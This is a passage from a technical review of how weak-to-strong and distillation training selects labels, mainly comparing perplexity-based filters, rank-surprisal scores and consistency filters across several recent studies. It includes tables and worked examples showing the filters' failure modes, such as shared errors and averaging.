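With three teachers, it is hard to tell a general rule from a peculiarity of one of them. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) used eleven teachers, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and five students, ranging from 3 billion to 14 billion. Each teacher answered 5,000 math problems three times, and each student trained separately on each set of answers. Unlike Just and colleagues, they compared teachers partly by the share of final answers that were correct, so the training data evidently included wrong answers.

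A teacher's own accuracy was a poor predictor of its student's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the largest teacher, scored 91.1% on the math benchmarks, and the 3B student it taught scored 29.6%. The same student scored 34.2% with Qwen 3 8B, which itself scored only 82.5%, and 22.9% with GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 88.3%. Results also depended on which student a teacher was paired with. R1 was one of the two best teachers for an 8B Llama student but only sixth or seventh for two of the smaller Qwen students. Yang and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing a teacher by size or model family.

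They measured each indicator with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. Averaged over the students, the correlation with performance after training (ignoring the sign) was 0.01 for the teacher's size, 0.23 for its benchmark score and 0.33 for purity, the share of its traces with correct answers. This matters for weak labels because purity alone was a weak predictor of how much a student learned. However, these teachers were all fairly accurate, so purity would probably matter more if some were wrong most of the time.

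Perplexity did better, but not by enough to be reliable. Average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity, had a correlation of 0.49. The 7B student's results suggest why:

| Teacher | Perplexity under the student | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small | 1.73 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron Super | 1.82 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.92 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 2.16 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.29 | 47.8 |
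| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.90 | 42.7 |

Examples with mid-range perplexity give better results than those with the highest or lowest perplexity, as Marion and colleagues also found for web text.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of step scoring that uses the few sentences before each token as context. Its correlation was 0.51, barely above the 0.49 for the whole response. This discouraging result is the best available check on step scoring, but the two teams may not have computed the same quantity. Removing context should make text harder to predict, and in Yang and colleagues' data it does, with average surprisal rising from 0.65 to 1.16 for Qwen 3 8B's traces. In Just and colleagues' table of teachers, the step scores are much closer to zero than the whole-response scores, as if less context had made the traces easier to predict. Weighting every step equally may explain part of that, but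 Just and colleagues also report that the full context raises a token's log-probability by about 1, so the scales of their two scores are hard to reconcile.

### Rewarding answers that are unexpected but plausible

Yang and colleagues argue that a good trace should differ from what the student would normally write while still using tokens that the student considers plausible. A token's probability can't show both. They therefore add its rank, which is 1 if the student considers it the most likely next token, 2 if one other token is more likely, and so on. If $r_t$ is the rank of the $t$-th token and $p_t$ its probability, their rank-surprisal ratio is

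$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(r_t, 100)}{\sum_t -\log p_t}.$$

A lower ratio is better. It requires tokens that are improbable (a large denominator) but still near the top of the student's list (a small numerator). The cap of 100 stops a few very strange tokens from dominating the sum.

Here are three invented answers of four tokens each:

| Answer | Probabilities | Ranks | Perplexity | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
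| Familiar | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.22 | 5.06 |
| Unexpected but plausible | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 3.43 | 1.42 |
| Alien | 0.01, 0.02, 0.005, 0.01 | 20, 12, 40, 25 | 100 | 5.27 |

The lowest-perplexity rule picks the first answer, while the ratio picks the second. Both avoid the third.

The ratio's correlation with results after training averaged 0.86 across the five students. Without the cap, it fell to 0.70. A cap of 500 gave 0.82, but a cap of 50 gave only 0.70, so the choice of cap matters more than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call the method robust. Sampling 200 traces per teacher gave much the same correlation as using all 5,000.

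They then repeated the kind of test that MACPO's rule needs, choosing one answer to each question and comparing the result with random choice. Each problem had 33 candidate traces, three from each teacher:

| Student | Random | Lowest perplexity | Lowest RSR | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
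| Qwen 3 4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

The lowest-perplexity rule gained 1.1 points over random choice on average, and the ratio gained 7.3. As in Just and colleagues' experiment, one well-chosen teacher did nearly as well as the best selection method. Yang and colleagues found that teacher by training on every teacher's data, which is usually too expensive.

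They also tried to identify good teachers among six candidates, using 200 traces from each. Students taught by the two teachers with the lowest ratio scored 48.3 on average, close to the 48.7 from the two best teachers. The two with the lowest perplexity gave 45.6, about the same as the two largest teachers (45.7).

#### The ratio can reward mistakes

None of this makes the ratio a good filter for weak labels. Imagine a correct ten-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 and rank 1. Now replace one token with a plausible mistake that has probability 0.05 and rank 2:

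| Answer | Perplexity | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 9.49 |
| With one plausible mistake | 1.48 | 2.79 |

The correct answer scores better on perplexity, but the mistake scores much better on the ratio, which favors tokens that are unexpected but plausible. Most such tokens may be useful new reasoning when the teachers are strong, but many will be errors when the teachers are weak, and nobody seems to have measured how the ratio behaves in that case.

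### The effect of the student's size

If familiar answers are easy to learn but teach little, the best choice may depend on how much a student can learn. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested this in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, with students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B wrote answers to the 12,000 problems in a math dataset. For each problem, one training set included the answer to which the student assigned the highest likelihood, and another included the answer with the lowest. Training on either set ran for five epochs (full passes through the data), with four checkpoints per epoch.

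During the first epoch, the most likely answers did better on almost every benchmark at every size. With more training, the result changed for the larger students. These are the best average scores over ten benchmarks at any checkpoint:

| Student | Most likely answers | Least likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | at least 24.16 | 16.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 33.38 | 24.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 45.41 | 46.19 |
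| Qwen 3 8B | 66.64 | 70.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.10 | 20.93 |

The 8B Qwen student trained on likely answers scored 66.16 within a quarter of an epoch and learned little more after that. The version trained on unlikely answers started at 57.72, overtook it early in the third epoch and stayed ahead. The 7B student's result is much less certain, since training on unlikely answers gave the higher score at only 5 of its 20 checkpoints. The smallest students trained on unlikely answers never caught up, and the 1.5B model sometimes just repeated the question and a wrong answer.

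Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model. Let $w_0$ be the student's parameters before training and $w_*$ the teacher's. Training takes the student to

$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P(w_* - w_0),$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that the data reveal and the student can represent. If the student is at (0, 0), the teacher is at (3, 4) and the data reveal only the first coordinate, training ends at (3, 0). Unlikely answers may reveal more of what the teacher knows, but a small student can't represent all of it.

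In that model, getting closer to the teacher is always good. A weak teacher's $w_*$ includes its mistakes, so a more capable student can learn more of those too. Dang and colleagues' argument for giving large students unlikely answers therefore doesn't apply to weak labels.

Size alone may not explain the results. The Qwen students come from two generations, and some had already trained on instructions or mathematics. The 8B Qwen model was far ahead of the others from the start, so the effect attributed to capacity may partly come from prior knowledge. The comparison between Llama students is somewhat cleaner. The 3B model did better with likely answers on nine of ten benchmarks, while the 8B model did slightly better with unlikely ones. All of these scores come from the best checkpoint, chosen after testing, which makes small differences less trustworthy.

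Another problem is the use of only two teachers. A Qwen student probably finds Qwen's style more likely than Gemma's, so choosing between likely and unlikely answers may largely have meant choosing between teachers. In Just and colleagues' single-teacher experiments, the 7B math student did better with Gemma's answers than with Qwen's (0.448 against 0.412 when using the most likely third of each teacher's answers), while the general 7B student did better with Qwen's. Some of the reversal at 7B could therefore come from a difference between the teachers rather than from a general benefit of unlikely answers.

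Yang and colleagues tested more teachers and also found a weaker link between average surprisal and results in larger students. The correlation was 0.70 for their 3B student, 0.55 for the 4B and 7B students, 0.42 for the 8B and 0.24 for the 14B. A strong student in weak-to-strong training could be much larger than any of these, so perplexity may be an even weaker guide to which correct answers it will learn from.

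### Choosing between several weak teachers

For short answers in a similar style, there is little reason to replace ordinary perplexity with step scoring. The two scores will be close when an answer has only a few steps, and step scoring takes more computation. Just and colleagues used a separate language model to divide solutions into steps, and the scoring model then needs one forward pass per step instead of one per answer.

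Step scoring is worth trying when solutions run to thousands of tokens and the teachers differ in how much they repeat themselves or comment on their work. A trial on about 200 questions should be enough to compare the teachers' average scores under both methods. If their ranking changes, the whole-response score probably reflects style. Yang and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that the step score is then right. Both scores are also high for steps that follow correctly from an early mistake.

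Comparing answers from the same teacher is safer than comparing across teachers. With several weak teachers, one could sample a few answers from each, keep the likeliest from each teacher, and then choose between teachers on other grounds, such as a small set of checked answers. One could also subtract each teacher's average log-probability from the scores of its answers, so that each answer is judged relative to that teacher's average. This would remove a constant preference for one teacher's style, but also any real difference in quality between teachers, and none of these studies tested it.

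Even among correct answers, the one with the lowest perplexity is a poor choice when one teacher is especially repetitive or writes very much like the student. It may also be a poor choice when the student is large and will train for several epochs. A small student, or one that will see the data only once, benefits more from low-perplexity answers.

Reversing the rule would be a mistake for weak labels that nobody has checked. The least likely answers may contain more for a large student to learn, but they may also contain more of the teacher's errors. The rank-surprisal ratio has a similar weakness. It makes more sense to first remove wrong answers with a check that doesn't depend on fit, and then favor the less familiar of those that remain. Without such a check, choosing the lowest perplexity is probably still safer than either alternative, although the student may learn less from the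 correct answers selected this way.

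## Wrong answers that get low perplexity

Even when a perplexity filter works well, it keeps some wrong answers, for three main reasons. The student may be prone to the same mistake as the teacher. It may give the mistake a low probability, but with so many easy tokens around it that the average hardly moves. Or the answer may have a predictable form, like a stock refusal, whatever its content. The student's token probabilities look different in each case, and so does the remedy:

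| Cause | Token probabilities under the student | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | High everywhere, including at the mistake | Evidence from outside the student |
| Averaging | High, with one sharp drop at the mistake | Scoring tokens or steps separately |
| Form | High, and nearly as high without the question | Subtracting the score without the question |

### Mistakes the student would also make

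Suppose a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. Its average speed is 48 km/h, because the slow leg takes longer, but 50 is a tempting answer. If the strong model gives 50 a probability of 0.6 and 48 only 0.3, a weak label of 50 gets a lower perplexity than a label of 48. Any cut-off that keeps the correct label then also keeps the wrong one.

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of questions that many people answer wrongly, is the best-known early evidence that models learn common misconceptions. In the original experiments, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Today's models are far stronger and may well avoid the famous misconceptions, but more recent models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

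Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option:

| Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on the HELM leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard | 42% | 13% |

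*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is harmless, because any two good forecasters will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, but this applies to human forecasters too.

The earlier example, where 96% of the kept labels were correct, assumed that the teacher and student gave the same answer only 10% of the time when both were wrong. At the rates for multiple-choice questions, the share of correct labels drops to 84% if wrong answers match 42% of the time and to 79% if they match 60% of the time. The filter may do better on written answers, because multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options and often include a tempting one.

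#### More accurate models share more of their errors

Kim and colleagues also looked for features that make two models agree on mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model adding about 5 points.

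The filter can catch mistakes that the student doesn't share, and a much weaker teacher should make more of these. As teachers improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the student will probably share a larger fraction of them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for chance agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

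Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws it from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two models that are equally accurate but otherwise independent. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.28. A value of 0 means that accuracy alone explains the agreement.

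One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of models in the same group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

Goel and colleagues then trained students on weak labels, using 12 teacher-student pairs and 15 language tasks. Students gained less on tasks where they already resembled the teacher, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student shrinks the correlation to −0.35, so much of it reflects differences in accuracy. The result shows that similarity limits what weak labels can add, but the experiments did not filter the labels, so they don't show how many shared errors a filter would keep.

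#### The filter concentrates shared errors

Take again the 1,000 labels of which 400 are wrong, and suppose that 100 of the mistakes are shared errors. The filter keeps 85 of these, because the student finds them likely, and only 75 of the other 300:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 600 | 480 |
| Shared errors | 100 | 85 |
| Other errors | 300 | 75 |
| Purity | 60% | 75% |
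| Shared errors among all errors | 25% | 53% |
| Shared errors among all labels | 10% | 13% |

Filtering improves purity, but shared errors rise from a quarter of all errors to more than half. They also make up a slightly larger fraction of the kept labels. A stricter cut-off would normally raise their share of the errors further, because it removes the other errors first.

It is less clear how much harm these wrong labels do. A student that already gives 50 km/h a probability of 0.6 changes less when trained on that label than when trained on a wrong label it considers unlikely. But training still raises the probability of 50, and if the filter has also dropped the labels that say 48, no labels remain to counteract this. Burns and colleagues found that students improve least on teachers whose errors they can reproduce, which is another reason for concern.

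#### Finding and removing them

Shared errors are hard to find because they look like the student's best answers. One way to look for them is to check a sample of labels and sort it by perplexity. The error rate should fall towards zero at the low end. If it levels off at, say, 10%, much of the remaining error is probably shared. Another sign is that the mistakes cluster around one topic or type of problem.

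Asking the student the same question several times probably won't expose wrong answers that get low perplexity. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had a fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model write several texts on each topic and grouped the claims that matched. Whether a claim appeared in more than one text was almost no help in judging whether it was true. For AI topics, 25% of the groups of unsupported claims appeared in more than one text, compared with 20% of the groups of supported claims. For science topics, the figures were 23% and 24%.

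A language model acting as judge has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A strong student has the same problem when it checks a weaker teacher's labels.

Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across all the judges, a model's score correlated with its similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average, and a link remained after controlling for accuracy. The study measured similarity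 in answers, so it doesn't show that judges prefer text because it has low perplexity. Still, a similar model's approval is weak evidence that a filter has worked.

Information that doesn't come from the student can help catch these errors. A program can recompute the arithmetic or run the code in a label, and a person can check the topics where errors cluster. Using a scoring model from another developer is easier, but the gain may be small, since sharing a developer raises models' agreement on errors by only 2 to 7 points. Not training the scoring model on the teacher's labels also helps, for the reasons given earlier.

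### A false figure among easy tokens

In other cases the student gives the mistake a very low probability, and the filter keeps the answer anyway, as in the earlier 100-token example. Suppose again that the wrong answer has 99 tokens at 0.9 and a false figure at 0.01, while the correct one, in a less familiar style, has 99 tokens at 0.85 and the right figure at 0.6. Adding up the negative log-probabilities shows where the difference comes from:

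| | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99 ordinary tokens | 10.43 | 16.09 |
| The figure | 4.61 | 0.51 |
| Total | 15.04 | 16.60 |
| Average per token | 0.150 | 0.166 |
| Perplexity | 1.162 | 1.181 |

The wrong answer has the lower perplexity even though the student gives the right figure 60 times the probability of the false one. The wrong answer's style gives it an advantage of only 0.057 per token, but over 99 ordinary tokens this adds up to 5.66, which outweighs its disadvantage of 4.09 on the figure. With 71 ordinary tokens or fewer, the correct answer would have had the lower perplexity.

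Averaging hides the mistake from the filter, but the student still trains on it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the false figure gets the strongest push (0.99, compared with 0.10 for each of the tokens around it). Hidden errors are worse than shared ones in one respect, because the student had the right answer and training on the label teaches it a false one.

Hidden errors are much easier to find than shared ones. A plot of the surprise at each token shows a spike at the false figure, so one remedy is to rank answers by their most surprising token, or by the average of the few most surprising ones. In the example, the highest surprise at any token is 4.61 in the wrong answer and 0.51 in the correct one.

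Ranking answers by their most surprising token works less well on long answers, because correct text contains surprising tokens too. If each token of a correct answer has a 0.5% chance of being this surprising for a harmless reason, such as an unusual turn of phrase, a 400-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The ranking would then mostly penalize length.

It helps to look only at tokens where a mistake would matter, such as numbers, names and final answers, and to compare each one with the student's most likely token. If the student gave a different number a probability of 0.9, the label contradicts a confident prediction. If its most likely token had a probability of only 0.05, the student had no clear prediction, and the label's low probability is weak evidence of a mistake. The step scoring described in the previous section is a compromise between judging single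 tokens and averaging over the whole answer.

### How far averaging can hide a mistake

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a model can fail at a task while perplexity barely registers the failure. Their task is copying: the model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to write the same string again. The argument has three steps:

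1. Take a string that the model copies correctly at every length, with a probability of at least $1 - \gamma$ for each correct bit, where $\gamma$ is below one half.
2. Flip one bit of the input. If the string is long enough, this hardly changes the model's predictions. It therefore writes the original string again, which is now wrong.
3. Compute the model's average surprise at the correct copy of the new string. Only the flipped bit is unexpected, and the average divides its surprise by the length of the string.

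For any small number $\epsilon$, the average surprise at a long enough string of this kind is below

$$-\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon.$$

If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, $\gamma$ is 0 and the perplexity of the new strings approaches 1, its best possible value, even though the model copies every one of them wrongly.

The second step relies on an earlier theorem about transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The theorem applies to standard text-generating transformers and covers most of the common ways of encoding a token's position. The third step assumes that the software enforces an upper limit on the surprise of a single token.

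Veličković and colleagues tested this with a string of zeros and the same string ending in a 1. They used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. As the strings grew longer, each model's predictions for the two inputs became more alike, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, and the perplexities moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes gave high probability to ending the line or its turn too early, so they support the trend but not a precise curve.

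The theorem is about evaluating a model. The text it scores is right and the model is wrong, whereas a filter has to catch text that is wrong when the model may be right. The claim in step 2 is therefore not needed for labels, but the arithmetic in step 3 carries over. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.99 to every token of a correct label, and a wrong label differs only in one token, which has a probability of 0.01:

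| Tokens | Perplexity of the correct label | Perplexity of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.010 | 1.599 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.058 |
| 1,000 | 1.010 | 1.015 |

In a 1,000-token solution, almost any difference in style affects perplexity more than the mistake does, assuming the tokens after the mistake stay predictable, as they often do when the rest of the solution follows from it. Veličković and colleagues likewise attribute nearly all of their copying results to averaging. But they prove only that such strings exist, so their theorem can't be used to estimate how many wrong labels a filter will keep.

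#### Choosing a scoring model by its perplexity

According to another part of the same work, the copy of the student that gives the lowest perplexity to a set of checked answers isn't always the most accurate. This matters when choosing which copy should compute the scores.

Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1 - \gamma$. Its average surprise at the true answers is

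$$-a \log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma.$$

On two-choice questions, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 60% confident in its answer has an average log loss of 0.55. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a log loss of 0.50. The second model therefore has lower perplexity, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

To see how often this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues saved checkpoints of a transformer while it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On new strings no longer than those it had trained on (up to 16 bits), the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so lower perplexity reliably meant better answers. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best answers had one of the worst perplexities.

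This doesn't affect comparisons between labels scored by the same model. But anyone choosing between scoring models should count how often each gives a right answer lower perplexity than a wrong one, especially if the questions differ from those it was trained on.

### Repetition, stock phrases and refusals

An answer can also have low perplexity because of the way it is written. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) pushed four language models towards particular topics by prompting, by fine-tuning or by changing their internal activations directly, and collected the models' texts. A separate 13-billion-parameter model computed each text's perplexity, and a larger model rated its fluency from 0 to 2.

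Over 48 combinations of model and method, average perplexity and average fluency had a rank correlation of 0. Some of their examples show why:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated six times | 4.29 |
| Plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's finance and population | 14.41 |
| A literary sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
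| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The meaningless repetition has the lowest perplexity of the five. The last text is grammatical, but it is short and puts a word in an unusual place, so the model has little context for predicting that word.

Perplexity can carry information about fluency even when the correlation between them is 0, because garbled text can have high perplexity while repetitive text has low perplexity, and the two effects can cancel out. The models with altered activations also repeated themselves far more than a normal weak teacher would. For ordinary labels, the result is better read as a warning about the labels with the lowest perplexity than as a reason to ignore perplexity.

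A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The repeated carrot text has 3 different words out of 18, a ratio of 0.17. The ratio takes almost no compute to calculate and is a useful check on the labels with the lowest perplexity. It falls as texts get longer, so it should be used only to compare texts of similar length. A good mathematical solution may also have a low ratio because it repeats the same symbols many times.

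Stock phrases, such as opening praise for the question or a closing offer of further help, also lower an answer's perplexity because their tokens are predictable, but they don't improve the answer.

Refusals may be the most serious case. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 5% to the first token of a standard refusal and 95% to each of the next 11, because the wording hardly varies. The refusal's perplexity is about 1.35. A correct answer in which every token has a probability of 70% has a perplexity of 1.43, so the filter ranks the refusal as the better label even though the student would rarely refuse. Only the first token reflects how unlikely the student is to refuse, and the other 11 mostly measure how predictable the wording is after that.

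This is a prediction from how the score works, and the size of the effect in real weak labels is unknown. It should be strongest with an instruction-tuned scoring model, which has probably seen the same refusal many times. Deleting every refusal would also remove good labels, because refusing is sometimes the right answer in harmlessness data like MACPO's.

One way to find these problems is to read the few dozen labels with the lowest perplexity and count how many share an opening, contain repeated text or are refusals. A more general test is to pair each answer with a different question from the dataset and recompute its perplexity. If the perplexity hardly changes, it mostly reflects the answer's form. Removing duplicates and cutting standard openings and closings before scoring handles the simplest cases.

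### Low perplexity and factual accuracy

A well-written text can still be false. Ramesh and colleagues directly compared perplexity with factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model from 2021, to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, including articles created after the model's pretraining data ended. They trained some versions with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can influence the model much.

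An automatic method then divided each text into claims and computed the share that the real article supported. For texts on the science topics, lower perplexity did not predict higher accuracy. Several texts had low perplexity but few supported claims, while others had high perplexity and many supported claims. The versions trained with privacy often had lower average perplexity on a topic than the ordinary version, but they were slightly less accurate overall. At the looser of two privacy settings, 53.6% of claims were supported, compared with 56.1% for the ordinary version.

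This is closer to the filter's task than the study of fluency, but the comparison runs across topics, so a topic's difficulty affects the result. The same is true of a filter with a cut-off, but not of a comparison between several teachers' answers to the same question. Ramesh and colleagues plot the relationship but don't give a correlation, so a weak link could still exist. The automatic check agreed only modestly with human annotators on whether the source supported a claim. GPT-J also had little knowledge of many of these topics, whereas the filter relies on the student having more knowledge than the teacher.

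With those caveats, the result fits the other evidence. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its perplexity mostly reflects whether a text reads like an encyclopedia article, and a false article can read that way as easily as a true one.

### Subtracting the answer's likelihood without the question

If part of an answer's score comes from wording that would be likely after any question, one can try to subtract that part. The corrected score compares the answer's average log-probability with and without the question:

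$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)\right].$$

A high $s$ means the question makes the answer much more likely. The filter then keeps the answers with the highest $s$ instead of those with the lowest perplexity. EleutherAI's guide to scoring multiple-choice options includes the same kind of correction.

The following values are invented. The third answer is the second with one figure changed, as in the earlier 100-token example:

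| Answer | Average log-probability with the question | Without the question | Corrected score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
| Correct answer | −0.45 | −1.20 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| Same answer with a false figure | −0.49 | −1.20 | 0.71 | 1.63 |
| Restates the question and stops | −0.35 | −2.50 | 2.15 | 1.42 |

The refusal ranks first by ordinary perplexity but last after the correction. The correction removes the advantage of repetition in the same way, because a third copy of a sentence is highly predictable with or without the question and so adds almost nothing to the corrected score.

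But the correction now favors the last answer, which just repeats the question. Its words are easy to predict after reading the question and hard to predict without it, so the difference is large. Removing restatements of the question before scoring reduces this problem but doesn't solve it for answers that paraphrase it.

The correction also doesn't help with false figures in otherwise good answers. Without the question, the right and wrong figures are about equally likely, so subtracting changes both scores by the same amount and leaves the gap at 0.04. The correction can even favor shared errors. The student gives 50 km/h a high probability because of the question about the two speeds, and this improves the wrong answer's corrected score.

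The correction can also mislead on short answers, because an answer may be common for good reason. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 with the question and 0.6 without it, and "no" 0.3 with the question and 0.1 without it. The corrected score is 0.15 for "yes" and 1.10 for "no", so the filter would choose the answer that the student considers less likely. On long answers, the correction has less effect. The first few sentences usually reveal the question, so the remaining words have similar probabilities with and without it, and the score depends mostly on the opening.

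There is also no single correct way to leave out the question. A pretrained model given only a start marker spreads its probability over all kinds of web text, so it assigns every answer a low probability. Replacing the question with a neutral instruction, such as "Write an answer", makes the comparison fairer, but the result depends on the instruction. The extra score also requires a second forward pass for each label, which roughly doubles the compute.

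The correction is therefore probably more useful for screening than for ranking. One could set aside the answers whose probability hardly changes when the question is included, check whether any of them are justified refusals, and rank the rest by ordinary perplexity. This avoids rewarding answers that repeat the question and still catches most answers that would fit any question.

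## Right answers that the filter throws away

A perplexity filter also discards correct labels, starting with those that would have changed the student most. If the student gives a correct one-token label a probability of 0.98, the label's perplexity is 1.02, and the fine-tuning gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of only 0.02. If the probability is 0.02, the perplexity is 50 and the gradient's magnitude is 0.98. Almost any cut-off keeps the first label and drops the second.

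How much this matters depends on why the correct label is surprising:

| Reason for the surprise | Example of a correct label | Does the surprise suggest an error? |
|---|---|---|
| The question is hard | The answer to a competition problem that the student usually gets wrong | A little |
| The student lacks a fact | "14 days", after a shop shortened its return period from 30 days | No, if the teacher has newer information |
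| Only the supervisor knows the rule or preference | A reply to a patient that leaves out the dose, because the clinic wants it that way | No |

Suppose the shop changed its policy after the student's pretraining ended. The student gives "30" a probability of 0.9 and "14" a probability of 0.02. A capable student's probabilities look the same when a weak teacher has made a mistake. A better student may even be more confident in the old policy, because it has learned more from the old web pages.

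For rules and preferences, a correct label is one that matches what the supervisor wants. If a student plays better chess than its supervisor, its disagreement about a move is good evidence that the move is bad, but its skill at chess doesn't make it a better judge of whether the commentary should be two sentences long. The student can still help find slips. If 95 of 100 labels follow the two-sentence rule, a student trained on other labels from the same supervisor will assign high perplexity to the five exceptions, mostly because it has learned the supervisor's rule and not because it is more capable.

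One remedy is to put the missing information into the scoring prompt. With the new return policy in the context, "14" should become likely and "30" unlikely. Adding a clinic's written guidelines should help in the same way. Often, though, nobody has written the rule down, and people collect labels because examples are easier to give than rules.

### Hard questions disappear first

Shi and colleagues measured how filtering changes the questions that remain. Their filter uses the weak teacher's consistency and not the strong student's perplexity, so it is a relative of the perplexity filter and no direct test of it. The method has two stages, the first covering steps 1 and 2 below and the second covering steps 3 and 4:

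1. The weak teacher answers each question ten times, showing its working. The most common final answer becomes the label, and its share of the ten answers is the teacher's confidence.
2. The student trains only on labels whose confidence reaches a threshold.
3. This trained student answers the discarded questions several times, and the method again keeps only the consistent answers.
4. A fresh copy of the original student trains on both sets.

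The experiments used about 7,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 6,000 from MATH, a set of competition-style problems. The labels became more accurate as the threshold rose, but the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. Counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%.

The students' scores on 500 MATH test problems show when the filter becomes too strict:

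| Confidence required of the teacher | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek 67B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 22.6% | – |

When all of the teacher's answers to a question had to agree, the Llama student scored below its teacher (23.8%), despite training on the cleanest labels. The best threshold for Llama was already too strict for DeepSeek, whose teacher was much weaker. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of hard and varied questions. That is plausible, but a stricter threshold also leaves fewer examples, which could explain part of the decline.

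The second stage brings back some of the discarded questions with new answers. In terms of performance gap recovered, the best results were:

| Models and benchmark | No filter | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

(A value above 100% means that the student did better than the copy trained on true labels, so that copy isn't a real ceiling.)

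Most of the improvement comes from the first filter, despite the questions it loses. The benefit of the second stage is less certain, because each figure comes from whichever of several thresholds scored best on the test set. For Llama on MATH, the second stage raised accuracy from 34.4% to 35.2%, or four more correct answers out of 500. With the same first-stage threshold, the other four second-stage thresholds all scored lower than the first stage alone. A larger test of the DeepSeek student on MATH is more encouraging, with its best score rising from 20.0% to 21.3%. On a multiple-choice science dataset, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student closed 50% of the gap without a filter, 58% after one stage and 61% after two.

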